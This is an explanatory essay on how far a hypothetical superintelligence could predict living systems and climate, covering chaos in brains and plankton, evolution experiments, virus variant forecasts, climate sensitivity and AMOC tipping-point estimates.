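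Some of this apparent luck is visible early. In 2005, Shane Rea and colleagues gave young adult worms a brief heat shock and measured how brightly a marker for one stress-response gene glowed. The brightness predicted up to a fourfold difference in how much longer the worms lived, but their offspring did not inherit this difference. Similarly, some flies walk straight towards a dark stripe while others wander, and they keep these habits for weeks. In 2020, Gerit Linneweber and colleagues traced part of the difference to how one group of visual neurons had happened to grow, which varied even among flies with nearly identical genes.

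In both cases, measuring the animal revealed something its genome could not. The same applies to predicting human disease. Suppose that each person's genome gives them a probability $p$ of developing an illness, and that everything else affects identical twins independently. If one twin is ill, the chance that the other is too is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

where $E$ is the average over the population. If genomes settled the matter, every $p$ would be 0 or 1 and this chance would be 100%. For schizophrenia, a 2018 study of Danish twins put it at about 33%. Even a perfect reader of genomes would therefore give the people who later develop schizophrenia odds of about one in three, on average. This is far above the usual risk of around 1%, but a long way from certainty. The true ceiling may be lower, because twins also share a womb and usually a home.

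The limit on how accurately a disease can be predicted depends on the disease. Someone with 40 or more repeats of a certain sequence in the gene for Huntington's disease will almost certainly develop it if they live long enough. A superintelligence could predict most common diseases better by combining the genome with blood tests, scans and a person's history. But some of the events that affect disease risk, such as an infection at the age of 30, will not have happened yet when a baby's genome is read.

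### Would a copy of a brain stay in step?

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that even if someone measured every connection and chemical in a brain and built an exact simulation, the copy would soon diverge from the original. They put the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons at typically less than a second, and conclude that even the most accurate copy physics allows would match a brain's chaotic behavior for no more than about a second. They explain that chaos at small scales can affect larger scales. The random motion of molecules might change when a protein opens, which changes when a neuron fires, which changes what a person does.

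One second is probably too short. An error of one part in ten billion takes about $\ln(10^{10}) \approx 23$ Lyapunov times to grow to full size. But if the Lyapunov time were one second, keeping a copy in step for a day would require an accuracy of one part in $10^{37,500}$.

It is less certain how chaotic brains are. Nautilus' *Your brain is on the brink of chaos* reports that the strongest evidence of chaos comes from single cells, such as the squid's giant nerve fibre, which fires unpredictably at some salt concentrations. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike from a neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to, which suggests that small disturbances spread fast. But a scientist quoted by RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, says the question is "still a debate". AI Impacts says an unbroken chain of chaos from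 atoms to behaviour is hard to demonstrate, but considers it likely in some part of the brain in some circumstances.

Input from the senses may suppress chaos in the brain. Kanaka Rajan, Larry Abbott and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 2010 that a strong enough rhythmic input can do this in a simulated neural network. The activity of two copies of a brain might therefore stay more similar if both were watching the same film than if both were in the dark.

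Even if the copy diverges, it may still behave like the original. If Heninger and Johnson are right, rewinding a person to last Monday and changing only the random motion of the molecules in their brain would also make the second Monday diverge from the first, perhaps within a minute. The person might choose different words at breakfast, but would have the same memories, skills and temperament. We can't reasonably ask a simulation to match the person more closely than that. Researchers at RIKEN built a model network in which chaos makes individual neurons fire irregularly, but their average firing over time still reliably represents where an object is.

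A simulation of this kind would not have to track the real molecules, since random numbers with the right statistics could replace them. Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why this might not be enough. First, the statistics may themselves be unstable. Someone who is evenly torn about taking a job abroad could go either way, and a few years later the two possible versions of that person might have different habits and opinions. A forecaster could run a thousand copies and count how many leave, but would get only odds. Second, there may be no level of detail at which the finer effects average out, in which case any simplified brain would get even the odds wrong. Researchers could test this by building a simplified brain and comparing its behaviour with the real animal's, but the worm and fly models are still too incomplete for that.

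Divergence therefore matters much more for a plan that depends on what someone will say at a particular moment next week than for one that depends on what they usually do.

### Are organisms beyond mathematics?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) go further than Heninger and Johnson. They claim that no one can model a complex system such as the human brain mathematically in a way that a computer could run, and that AI as intelligent as people is therefore impossible. One of their reasons is that such systems keep changing and react differently in each new context, so records of their past are not a fair sample of their future.

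Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and don't prove that no other kind of theory could work. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* (2024), they respond to a collection of papers about their book and still disagree with their critics.

A useful forecast doesn't need the complete model that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. They may well be right that no set of equations will reproduce everything a brain does. But Shiu's simulation predicted which neurons make a fly eat, even though it left out neuropeptides, learning and the shapes of the neurons. Vets can predict what an anaesthetic will do to a dog without a model of its brain. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger when an animal faces conditions its species has never met, because there are no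 records to learn from.

### Paths, habits and responses

*Trajectory prediction* looks possible only for short periods. *Examining the evolution of phase-space elements for C.elegans locomotion* (2025) analysed nine recordings of swimming worms and found two positive Lyapunov exponents, meaning that small errors grow in two independent directions. *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025) describes evidence that a foraging worm behaves like a chaotic system with only seven variables, though researchers disagree about the number. A superintelligence with a good camera could perhaps measure these variables and predict the worm's next few movements, but it would have to keep watching to know where the worm was an hour later.

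*Statistical prediction* is much easier. A biologist who has raised many batches of worms can say quite accurately what share of the next batch will be alive on day 20, without knowing which ones. Someone who has observed an individual's habits can predict those too, as with the flies that wander. These forecasts become unreliable when conditions change, and the forecaster then has to predict how the animals will respond.

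*Response prediction* is easier when the intervention is familiar. Models built from the wiring can already predict some reflexes and the effects of activating some single neurons. The effects of a new drug are much harder to predict, because it can act on every organ at once. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, even though they passed tests in cells and animals. Some fail for commercial reasons, but most turn out to be ineffective or unsafe. A superintelligence could probably predict many of these failures from existing data. For a drug with a new mechanism, it would still need to learn how human bodies react. Because people differ, a trial in ten volunteers could easily miss a reaction that affects one person in a thousand.

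## Could ecosystems and evolution be predicted?

To forecast the number of water fleas in a lake, an ecologist doesn't need to know what each one will do, because much of the randomness in individual lives averages out in the total. But species eat one another and compete for food, and those interactions can make the totals chaotic.

### How a few species produce chaos

Imagine a lake with one kind of alga and one kind of grazer. When algae are plentiful, the grazers multiply until they have eaten most of them. The grazers then starve, the algae recover, and the cycle starts again. Anyone who knows the cycle can predict it far ahead. In 1991, Alan Hastings and Thomas Powell studied what happens when a predator eats the grazers:

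$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x) - f(x)\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = f(x)\,y - g(y)\,z - my, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = g(y)\,z - nz$$

Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the amounts of algae, grazers and predators. Each grazer eats algae at rate $f(x)$, and each predator eats grazers at rate $g(y)$. Both rates level off when food is abundant. Grazers and predators die at rates $m$ and $n$.

The equations contain a fast cycle between algae and grazers and a slow one between grazers and predators, and each disrupts the timing of the other. For some feeding and death rates, the numbers never repeat, and two almost identical lakes eventually look completely different. This can't happen with only two species that breed continuously in constant conditions. If we plot their numbers against each other, they trace a line on a flat page that can't cross itself, so it has to settle down to a point or a loop. A third species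 adds a third dimension, so the line can pass over itself and never settle. The imaginary fish pond was chaotic with a single species only because its population changed in weekly jumps, which can overshoot.

Competition can have the same effect. In theory, the number of species that coexist at a steady balance can't exceed the number of resources that limit their growth, yet a drop of lake water holds dozens of algal species that need the same few nutrients. Huisman and Weissing (1999), in *Biodiversity of plankton by species oscillations and chaos*, offered an explanation. In their model, competition for several resources can keep the species' numbers fluctuating, sometimes chaotically, so the lake never reaches the balance at which the weaker competitors would die out.

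Some competitions do end, but the survivors can be very hard to predict. In *Fundamental Unpredictability in Multispecies Competition*, Huisman and Weissing (2001) modelled species competing for three resources and found several possible sets of survivors. The starting states that led to different outcomes were intermingled at ever finer scales, forming a fractal pattern. Scientific American's *Who Will Win?* quotes their comparison of the outcome to "a roll of the dice".

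If the border between two outcomes were smooth, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would remove 90% of the cases where the outcome is uncertain. With a fractal border, it might remove only 20%. Huisman and Weissing conclude that predicting the winners is impossible, but their conclusion applies only to starting states near such a border. Their result also comes from a model, and checking it in a real lake would require restarting the lake thousands of times.

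### Plankton in a tank

In *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (2008), Benincà, Huisman and colleagues found chaos in a real food web. The community lived in a plastic container with 90 litres of water from the Baltic Sea and a layer of sediment. It included bacteria, three groups of algae, the small animals that grazed on them, predators and scavengers. The temperature stayed at about 20 °C, and the lights followed the same schedule every day. The researchers analysed counts taken twice a week for 2,319 days, or hundreds to thousands of generations of most species.

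Although the conditions stayed constant, the species' numbers varied over several orders of magnitude. A neural network fitted to the records explained 70–90% of the variation in most species' numbers a few days ahead. Its forecasts were much worse 15–30 days ahead, which is 5–15 plankton generations.

Random noise can also make forecasts worse with time, so Benincà and colleagues looked for further evidence of chaos. Their network soon did significantly better than the best linear model, which suggests that the fluctuations followed complicated rules. They also estimated the Lyapunov exponent in two ways. The first method measured how fast similar past states had drifted apart. It gave an average of 0.057 per day, or a Lyapunov time of about 18 days, but it can mistake noise for chaos. The second method used a fitted model and is less affected by noise. It gave 0.04 per day, or a Lyapunov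 time of about 25 days.

Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, tested 172 records of wild populations and classified about a third as chaotic. A previous survey had found chaos in only one of 634 records. The difference probably comes from the method, since most earlier studies fitted equations for a single species and treated the effects of all other species as noise. When Rogers and colleagues did the same, the share classified as chaotic fell below 10%.

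The researchers found chaos in about 80% of the plankton records, 43% of the insect records and 16% of the mammal records. But nearly all the plankton records came from one place, and when the researchers counted each location once, the overall share was 21%. Errors also grew more slowly in larger animals. The Lyapunov exponent, which measures the rate of that growth, was inversely proportional to the sixth root of body mass. In a chaotic population of animals a million times heavier than water fleas, an error would therefore take about ten times as long to grow by the same factor.

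### Equations or past patterns

One way to forecast a population is to write equations like those for the food chain, estimate the feeding and death rates, and run them forward. Another is *empirical dynamic modelling*, which looks for similar past situations.

Suppose a lake has 50 units of algae this week and had 30 last week. The forecaster searches the records for similar pairs of weeks. In one, the algae went from 33 to 50, and the following week there were 70. In another, they went from 30 to 56, and then there were 60. If we plot each pair as a point, these two lie 3 and 6 units from the present one. The forecast is an average in which closer matches count for more:

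$$\hat{x} = \frac{e^{-3/3}\times 70 + e^{-6/3}\times 60}{e^{-3/3} + e^{-6/3}} \approx 67$$

Each distance is divided by the smallest one, and a real forecast would use more matches.

Last week's count matters because it contains information about species that nobody counted. If the algae count is 50 this week, there are probably few grazers if it was 30 last week, and many if it was 80. The mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, without noise, enough past values of one variable can usually replace measurements of all the others.

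Lorenz's search for matching weather failed, but a similar method can work for a food web because a few past values may describe its state well enough. Benincà and colleagues used six.

Pattern matching can even forecast better than the correct equations. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) simulated populations from known equations, added noise, and then used standard statistical methods to estimate the equations' parameters from the noisy data. The estimates were often far from the true values, so the equations gave poor forecasts. In *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, Hartig and Dormann (2013) replied that a simple change to the statistics solved the problem. Perretti and colleagues answered that the modified method still tended to make chaotic populations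 look stable. Both sides used the same kind of data, so better inference could reduce the problem.

Nobody knows the correct equations for real populations. Ye, Beamish and colleagues (2015), in *Equation-free mechanistic ecosystem forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling*, forecast the numbers of sockeye salmon returning to Canada's Fraser River. Environmental data significantly improved the pattern-based forecasts for nine salmon stocks but did not improve forecasts from the standard fisheries equation. The environment's effect may depend on the state of the population, and a simple equation misses this dependence.

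Models trained on past data predict less well when an ecosystem reorganises. *Beyond single-species models*, a 2025 study of desert rodents, compared a model that included interactions between species with a simpler one that didn't. The model with interactions usually gave better hindcasts, but it did slightly worse when its training data ended just before a drought changed which species were common.

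### Forecasts issued in advance

Hindcasts can overstate a method's accuracy because researchers often give the model the weather that actually occurred. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative avoids this in its NEON Ecological Forecasting Challenge, where anyone can forecast what instruments at sites across the United States will measure. The organisers score the forecasts when the data arrive. The main baseline is the average for the same calendar day in earlier years.

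Olsson, Carey and colleagues analysed 2023 forecasts for seven lakes, made 1 to 30 days ahead, in *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*. On average, 10 of 29 models beat the baseline for water temperature, and 6 of 15 did for dissolved oxygen. The best temperature models generally lost their advantage after 15–25 days, and only one, a machine-learning model, kept it for all 30. Beating the baseline was easiest in lakes that were unusually warm that year, because their past conditions were a poor predictor.

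Even this modest skill comes mostly from physics. Nine of the ten successful temperature models used forecasts of air temperature, and their skill may decline partly because the weather forecasts become less accurate. The challenge also asked for forecasts of chlorophyll, the usual measure of how much algae a lake contains, but Olsson and colleagues left these out because of problems with the data.

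Historical averages were harder to beat when forecasting the leaves of deciduous forests. *Predicting Spring Phenology in Deciduous Broadleaf Forests* reports the challenge's first round, in which 18 models forecast how green the canopy would be each day in spring at eight sites. Models based on the historical average for each day had the highest skill over the whole period.

Frequent measurements can keep a forecast useful for longer. *Probing the limits of predictability* (2018) combined a model of two predators and two kinds of prey with counts from a long plankton experiment. Correcting the model's current state whenever new counts arrived, much as weather services do with new observations, extended the forecast horizon.

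### AI models and global models

AI has not yet improved ecological forecasts as clearly as weather forecasts. Trantas, Mensio and colleagues (2025), in *BioAnalyst*, trained a neural network on 20 years of European data about climate, soil, vegetation and 28 species, then had it forecast a year ahead, month by month. To score it, they compared the species it predicted in each square of the map with those on record:

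$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 \times \text{species on both lists}}{\text{species predicted} + \text{species recorded}}$$

The average was 0.31, so if both lists had ten species, about three would match. The researchers didn't compare this score with a forecast that simply repeated the previous year, so it isn't clear how much skill the network has. They also warn that some of the declines it predicted correctly may have been declines in the number of people recording wildlife.

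Ecosystems are harder to predict in an unfamiliar climate. In *Tabular Foundation Models as Emulators for Forecasting Terrestrial Ecosystem Dynamics*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI models on present-day conditions to imitate ED, a slow simulation of forests, and then used them to make forecasts up to 2060. Under a high-emission scenario, errors in tree height and biomass were 3 to 12 times larger than at the same sites in the present climate. ED's forests gained an average of 2.3 kg of carbon per square metre, while one AI model predicted a gain of 0.4 and the other two predicted losses of about 3. An agent could fix this by also training on simulations of warmer climates, but its forecasts would then be only as good as ED's, and it is uncertain how well ED predicts the response of real forests.

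The Madingley model, which Mike Harfoot and colleagues published in 2014, is broader and simulates most plant and animal life on land and in the sea. No computer could follow every animal, so the model groups animals by traits such as body mass and diet, and calculates how each group eats, grows, breeds, moves and dies. Large-scale patterns emerge from these calculations, such as the mass of plant-eaters per tonne of plants. Because this coarse-graining leaves out named species, researchers can use the model to explore what might happen if large predators vanished from a region, but not to predict whether a particular alga will take over a particular lake.

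### A species with no record

A lake's records describe the species that already live there, so forecasting the effects of a new arrival requires evidence from elsewhere. Australia screens imported plants with a questionnaire on topics such as their climate needs, how they spread and whether they have become weeds in other countries. In 2008, Doria Gordon and colleagues reported that the questionnaire identified about 90% of major invaders and cleared about 70% of harmless plants in several parts of the world.

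That accuracy is less useful than it looks, because most introduced plants do little damage. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 become major invaders. The questionnaire would hold back 18 of them, but also about 294 of the 980 harmless plants. Only about 6% of the plants held back would be invaders. Banning them all may still be worthwhile, since a single invader can cost far more than several useful garden plants are worth.

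A history of invasion elsewhere is one of the best warning signs that an organism may become invasive, but a newly engineered organism has no such history. A forecaster can start from how its unmodified parent behaves, which would have worked for the alga that Szyjka and colleagues tested. This comparison helps less the more the organism differs from anything that has lived in the wild. Bouchet, Peterson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Better Model Transfers Require Knowledge of Mechanisms* that to apply a model in new conditions, a forecaster has to know why it worked in the old ones.

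A superintelligence might work out much of an alga's biology from its genome, but it would have more trouble with facts that depend on other species, such as whether a local grazer will learn to eat the alga or a local virus can infect it. Hanson thinks no simple theory can supply details of this kind.

Early observations can also mislead. People introduced the Nile perch, a large predatory fish, to Lake Victoria in the 1950s and 1960s. It remained uncommon in much of the lake until around 1980, then multiplied enormously, and perhaps 200 native fish species disappeared. A forecaster who extrapolated from the perch's first fifteen years there would have missed both changes.

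### Evolution in twelve flasks

Living things can also evolve into new forms. The best evidence on how repeatable evolution is comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*, all from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask containing a little sugar. The bacteria double six to seven times between moves, and they have passed 80,000 generations. The researchers regularly freeze samples so they can revive ancestors and make them compete with their descendants.

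Some results were very similar in all 12 flasks. The bacteria grew larger, lost the ability to live on a sugar called ribose, and became better at competing in the flask, quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski described the average competitive ability with a simple curve:

$$w(t) = (1 + bt)^a$$

Here $t$ is the number of generations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 20,000 generations alone, it predicted the next 30,000 well. By generation 50,000, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed.

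The genetic changes were partly repeatable. In 2016, Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues sequenced 264 genomes from the experiment. In populations with normal mutation rates, about half of the mutations that changed a protein were in 57 genes, which make up about 2% of the genome's protein-coding DNA. A forecaster could therefore have made good guesses about where mutations would accumulate, but not about the exact mutations or their order.

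The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Only one of the 12 populations has evolved the ability to eat it. This happened after about 31,000 generations, and that population then grew several times denser. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population, and the ability evolved again only in samples from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had apparently made the final step possible, or at least much more likely.

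In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported that *E. coli* evolved the same ability to use citrate within weeks in conditions that favoured it more strongly. A superintelligence that understood the bacterium's genes might have listed citrate use as a possibility in 1988 and estimated the odds. It could not have known which of 12 identical populations would evolve it, because that depended on chance mutations in single cells.

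### Forecasting viruses

Health agencies need forecasts of evolution every year. Experts choose the influenza strains for the northern winter's vaccine the previous February, to leave time for manufacturing. They sometimes choose badly. By the winter of 2014–15, the main strain had changed, and the vaccine reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for flu in the United States by only about 19%.

In 2021, Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues examined how mutations had spread in seasonal influenza. If mutations usually spread because they help the virus, one that is rising quickly and has reached 30% of samples should have much more than a 30% chance of taking over completely. The actual chance was close to 30%, as would be expected if mutations spread at random. Choosing a typical recent strain still gave a fairly good match to future viruses, so a forecast can be useful for a vaccine even if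 it doesn't identify which mutations will take over.

Coronavirus forecasts are accurate over shorter periods once a variant exists. If a variant has a constant growth advantage $s$ over its rivals, its share $p$ of infections follows

$$\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \frac{p(0)}{1-p(0)}\,e^{st}$$

A variant with 5% of infections and an advantage of 0.1 per day would reach about 51% after 30 days. In 2024, Eslam Abousamra, Marlin Figgins and Trevor Bedford tested models of this kind on past data. In countries that sequenced many samples, the 30-day forecasts of each variant's share were wrong by about 6 percentage points on average.

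But such a forecast can't include a variant that no one has found yet. Omicron, which scientists identified in November 2021, carried dozens of mutations and didn't descend from Delta, the dominant variant at the time. It replaced Delta in many countries within about two months. A forecast made that October from the known variants would have been wrong by January, even if its estimates of their growth were accurate.

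### Sensing, chaos or novelty

For the plankton in the tank, the forecasts failed mainly because they started with large errors. A forecast that explains 90% of the variation has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32% of the usual size of the fluctuations. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.04 per day, that error grows to the full size of the fluctuations in

$$T \approx \frac{1}{0.04}\ln\frac{1}{0.32} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

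For a forecast that explains 70%, the horizon is 15 days. These figures match the 15–30 day horizon that Benincà and colleagues observed. If an agent could reduce the starting error to 1% with better counts and a better model, the same formula would give about 115 days. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that sensing and modelling limit such forecasts before chaos does.

Further gains would be harder. Because of chaos, each tenfold reduction in error would extend the forecast by only about two months, and random births and deaths keep adding new errors. In a tank with 100 copepods, chance alone could change their number by around 10% in a generation. An open lake also depends on the weather, so an agent that can't forecast a storm three weeks ahead can't predict exactly how it will stir up the nutrients algae need.

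For a new species or an engineered organism, the first limit on prediction is usually novelty. A perfect count of everything in a lake wouldn't show whether the grazers will eat an alga they have never encountered, and a forecast that gets this wrong could fail within days. A tank test could settle that question, but evolution would slowly make the result out of date. After ten years in a lake, an alga that passed a fifty-day trial might have descendants with mutations that nobody had tested.

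## Could the planet's climate and its tipping points be predicted?

Paris will almost certainly be warmer in July 2080 than in January 2080, even though no one can forecast its weather three weeks ahead. This prediction doesn't require following the weather, because Europe receives much more sunlight in July and no arrangement of storms can cancel that. Climate projections rely on the same kind of reasoning. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that their goal is to estimate how the statistics of the weather will change when conditions such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air change.

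Past records alone can't supply those statistics, because they don't cover an atmosphere like that of 2080, so scientists start from the planet's energy balance. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and its temperature is steady only if it sends the same amount back to space. Added carbon dioxide blocks some of the outgoing heat, so the planet warms until the balance returns. Chaotic motion in the air and oceans moves heat around but has much less effect on the planet's total heat over several decades.

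### Warming from doubled carbon dioxide

The simplest estimate of the warming takes one division. Suppose that extra carbon dioxide traps $F$ watts per square metre, and that each degree of warming makes the planet lose another $\lambda$ watts per square metre. The temperature then rises by

$$\Delta T = \frac{F}{\lambda}$$

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.9 more watts per square metre. A warmer planet radiates more heat. If this were the only effect, $\lambda$ would be about 3.2 watts per square metre per degree, and the planet would warm by 1.2 °C.

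Other changes make $\lambda$ smaller. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, which takes off about 1.3. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground and sea, which takes off another 0.35. That leaves 1.57 before clouds. The IPCC's central estimate is that changes in clouds take off 0.42 more, but its 90% range runs from −0.10 to 0.94:

| Amount clouds take off | Resulting $\lambda$ | Warming |
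|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1.67 | 2.3 °C |
| 0.42 | 1.15 | 3.4 °C |
| 0.94 | 0.63 | 6.2 °C |

The errors are lopsided because $\lambda$ is in the denominator, so a small change in it has a larger effect when $\lambda$ is small. Much of the uncertainty concerns low clouds over the oceans, which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Their response to warming depends on air motions tens of metres across, but a typical climate model divides the air into boxes about 100 km wide.

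In 1979, a committee led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, despite 34 years of enormous growth in computing power. It has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4 °C by adding evidence such as the warming since the 1800s and the temperatures of past ice ages. Much of this progress came from combining several kinds of evidence more carefully, which a superintelligence should do well.

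### Where the uncertainty comes from

A projection for 2080 can also be wrong because people emit more or less than expected. These are the IPCC's 2021 estimates of global warming since the late 1800s, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Emissions | 2021–2040 | 2041–2060 | 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 °C (1.2–1.8) | 1.7 °C (1.3–2.2) | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.4) |
| Intermediate | 1.5 °C (1.2–1.8) | 2.0 °C (1.6–2.5) | 2.7 °C (2.1–3.5) |
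| Very high | 1.6 °C (1.3–1.9) | 2.4 °C (1.9–3.0) | 4.4 °C (3.3–5.7) |

The choice of emissions hardly matters for the next couple of decades, but by the end of the century it changes the central estimate by 2.6 °C, more than the range within any one row.

The third source of uncertainty is *internal variability*, the climate's chaotic fluctuations. These mostly cancel out in a twenty-year global average, but not in a single region. In 2015, Jennifer Kay and colleagues reported running one climate model 30 times with the same emissions, changing the starting air temperatures by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree. Over 50 years, winters in parts of North America became colder in some runs and much warmer in others.

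Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton showed in 2009 how to compare the three sources. If they are independent, their variances add up:

$$V = I^2 + M^2 + S^2$$

Here $I$ is the typical error from internal variability, $M$ the error from the models and $S$ the error from not knowing future emissions. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 °C for a region in the 2030s (invented figures, but the pattern is realistic), internal variability accounts for 71% of the variance, the models for 26% and emissions for 3%. If they are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 °C in the 2090s, the shares are 10%, 32% and 58%. For rainfall, Hawkins and Sutton found that emissions matter much less, and that internal variability and model error dominate in most regions.

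A superintelligence could mainly reduce $M$. Removing $M$ completely in the 2090s example would cut overall error by only about 18%, because the superintelligence would still have to guess what people will emit. But predicting the effect of a given path of emissions doesn't involve $S$, so a perfect model would halve the error. Better measurements of the slow-moving ocean might also reduce $I$ in forecasts some years ahead.

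Existing records may not be enough to perfect the model. As Beucler and colleagues point out, the historical record shows only one slow response to human influence, and the different influences changed together. Greenhouse gases warmed the planet while *aerosols*, tiny particles from burning fuel, cooled it. Suppose that greenhouse gases have trapped 3 watts per square metre and the planet has warmed by 1.1 °C. If aerosols blocked 0.5 watts, the remaining 2.5 watts warmed the planet by $1.1/2.5 = 0.44$ °C per watt. If aerosols blocked 1.5 watts, the remaining 1.5 watts warmed it by $1.1/1.5 = 0.73$ °C per watt. Both accounts fit the historical record. But if people cleaned up all the aerosols, total warming would reach 1.3 °C in the first case and 2.2 °C in the second, even with no further greenhouse gases. As with the alga and the bacterium, choosing between them takes another kind of evidence,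 such as satellite measurements of how particles change clouds.

### Can anyone date the collapse of an ocean current?

Parts of the climate may change abruptly rather than gradually. At a *tipping point*, a system shifts to a different stable state and doesn't return when conditions go back to what they were just before the shift. The polar ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) may have such points. In the AMOC, warm, salty water flows north, cools, sinks and returns at depth. Salt makes the water heavy enough to sink. If meltwater dilutes the salt, less water sinks and the current brings less salt north, which can weaken the current further.

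*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used sea temperature records to estimate when the circulation would collapse. The central estimate was 2057, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

The estimate relies on *critical slowing down*, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small disturbances. The standard model is

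$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -b\,(x^2 - \alpha)$$

where $x$ represents the strength of the current, $b$ sets its speed of response, and $\alpha$ shrinks as conditions worsen. The current settles at $x = \sqrt{\alpha}$ and recovers from a small disturbance at a rate of $2b\sqrt{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$, the recovery rate is zero and the current collapses. With yearly data, the correlation $\rho$ between one year's value and the next is $e^{-2b\sqrt{\alpha}}$, so

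$$(\ln \rho)^2 = 4b^2\alpha$$

If $\alpha$ shrinks steadily, $(\ln\rho)^2$ falls in a straight line, and the current collapses when that line reaches zero. Suppose $\rho$ is estimated at 0.37 in 1900 and 0.49 in 2000. Then $(\ln\rho)^2$ fell from about 1 to 0.5 in a century, and the current should collapse around 2100. But if the true value in 2000 was 0.54, the collapse would come around 2060, and if it was 0.44, around 2210. An estimate of $\rho$ from fifty yearly measurements is typically off by about 0.12 through chance.

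Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted the model to the data more efficiently. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method and two others. They first generated artificial records from a system that cannot tip, disturbed by noise that became more correlated over time. This method gave a date for a collapse every time, and the method in the worked example did so about three quarters of the time.

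All three methods also assume that the pressure on the system grows at a steady rate. Carbon dioxide's warming effect would keep growing steadily only in an extreme scenario in which fossil fuel use rises rapidly.

The data are also a problem, because nobody measured the AMOC directly until recently. Researchers instead use a "fingerprint", such as the temperature of the sea south of Greenland compared with the global average. Ships recorded few temperatures there in the 1800s, and the statistical methods that fill the gaps can make early fluctuations look too small and so create a false trend. When Ben-Yami and colleagues used a different temperature dataset, the predicted tipping date moved into the 3000s. When they also changed the fingerprint, it moved beyond 4700. Once they allowed for uncertainty in the observations, the possible dates ranged from 2050 to never.

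In 2021, Niklas Boers and Martin Rypdal found slowing down in part of the Greenland ice sheet. Ben-Yami and colleagues, who include Boers, also warn against using the threshold in that study to date a collapse. They still think slowing down can show that a system has become less stable, because this requires fewer assumptions than predicting when it will collapse.

### Later evidence on the Atlantic

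Researchers have since disagreed even about whether a loss of stability can be detected. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found the warning signal of slowing down in the eastern part of the far North Atlantic, both in observations and in climate models. The models matched the observed signal only when they warmed by more than the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that they make the AMOC too stable. But *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts who met in June 2026 broadly agreed that such signals are not yet reliable in the real world, partly because of false alarms. The experts also agreed that the AMOC will weaken, though not on how fast.

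One difficulty is choosing what to measure. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) found that one variable in a simple model gave no warning even when the whole circulation collapsed. Another difficulty is that a system may have more than two possible states. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, describes simulations in which Greenland has four alternatives to its present ice sheet, including ones where only the north or the south has collapsed. Slowing down doesn't show which state comes next. Predicting that requires a detailed model, which the warning signals were supposed to make unnecessary.

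Lohmann also explains why a threshold may not determine whether a system tips. A system pushed quickly can tip before it reaches the threshold that would apply to a slow push, and Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* (2026) reports a study that found the speed of warming especially important for the Atlantic currents. In some climate simulations, one run ends in a collapse and an almost identical run doesn't, even though both can show the same warning signs beforehand. Near the boundary between these outcomes, a superintelligence could give only probabilities, as with the competing plankton species.

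Physical models offer another way to estimate the odds. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, made the AMOC collapse in a detailed climate model by adding fresh water. The amount of fresh water that the current carries across the Atlantic's southern edge proved a useful warning sign, and the Atlantic now seems to be heading towards the warning level. A 2026 study used 21 simulations to estimate a 10–23% chance that a collapse is already unavoidable, according to tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi* (in Croatian). On average, 84 years passed between the point of no return and the collapse.

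These odds depend on how accurate the models are. *Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change* (2024) notes that the main international set of climate models shows no collapse this century. The length of the delay is also uncertain. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), an experiment in reviewing climate research with AI, cites a study in which the delay could last up to 1,300 years.

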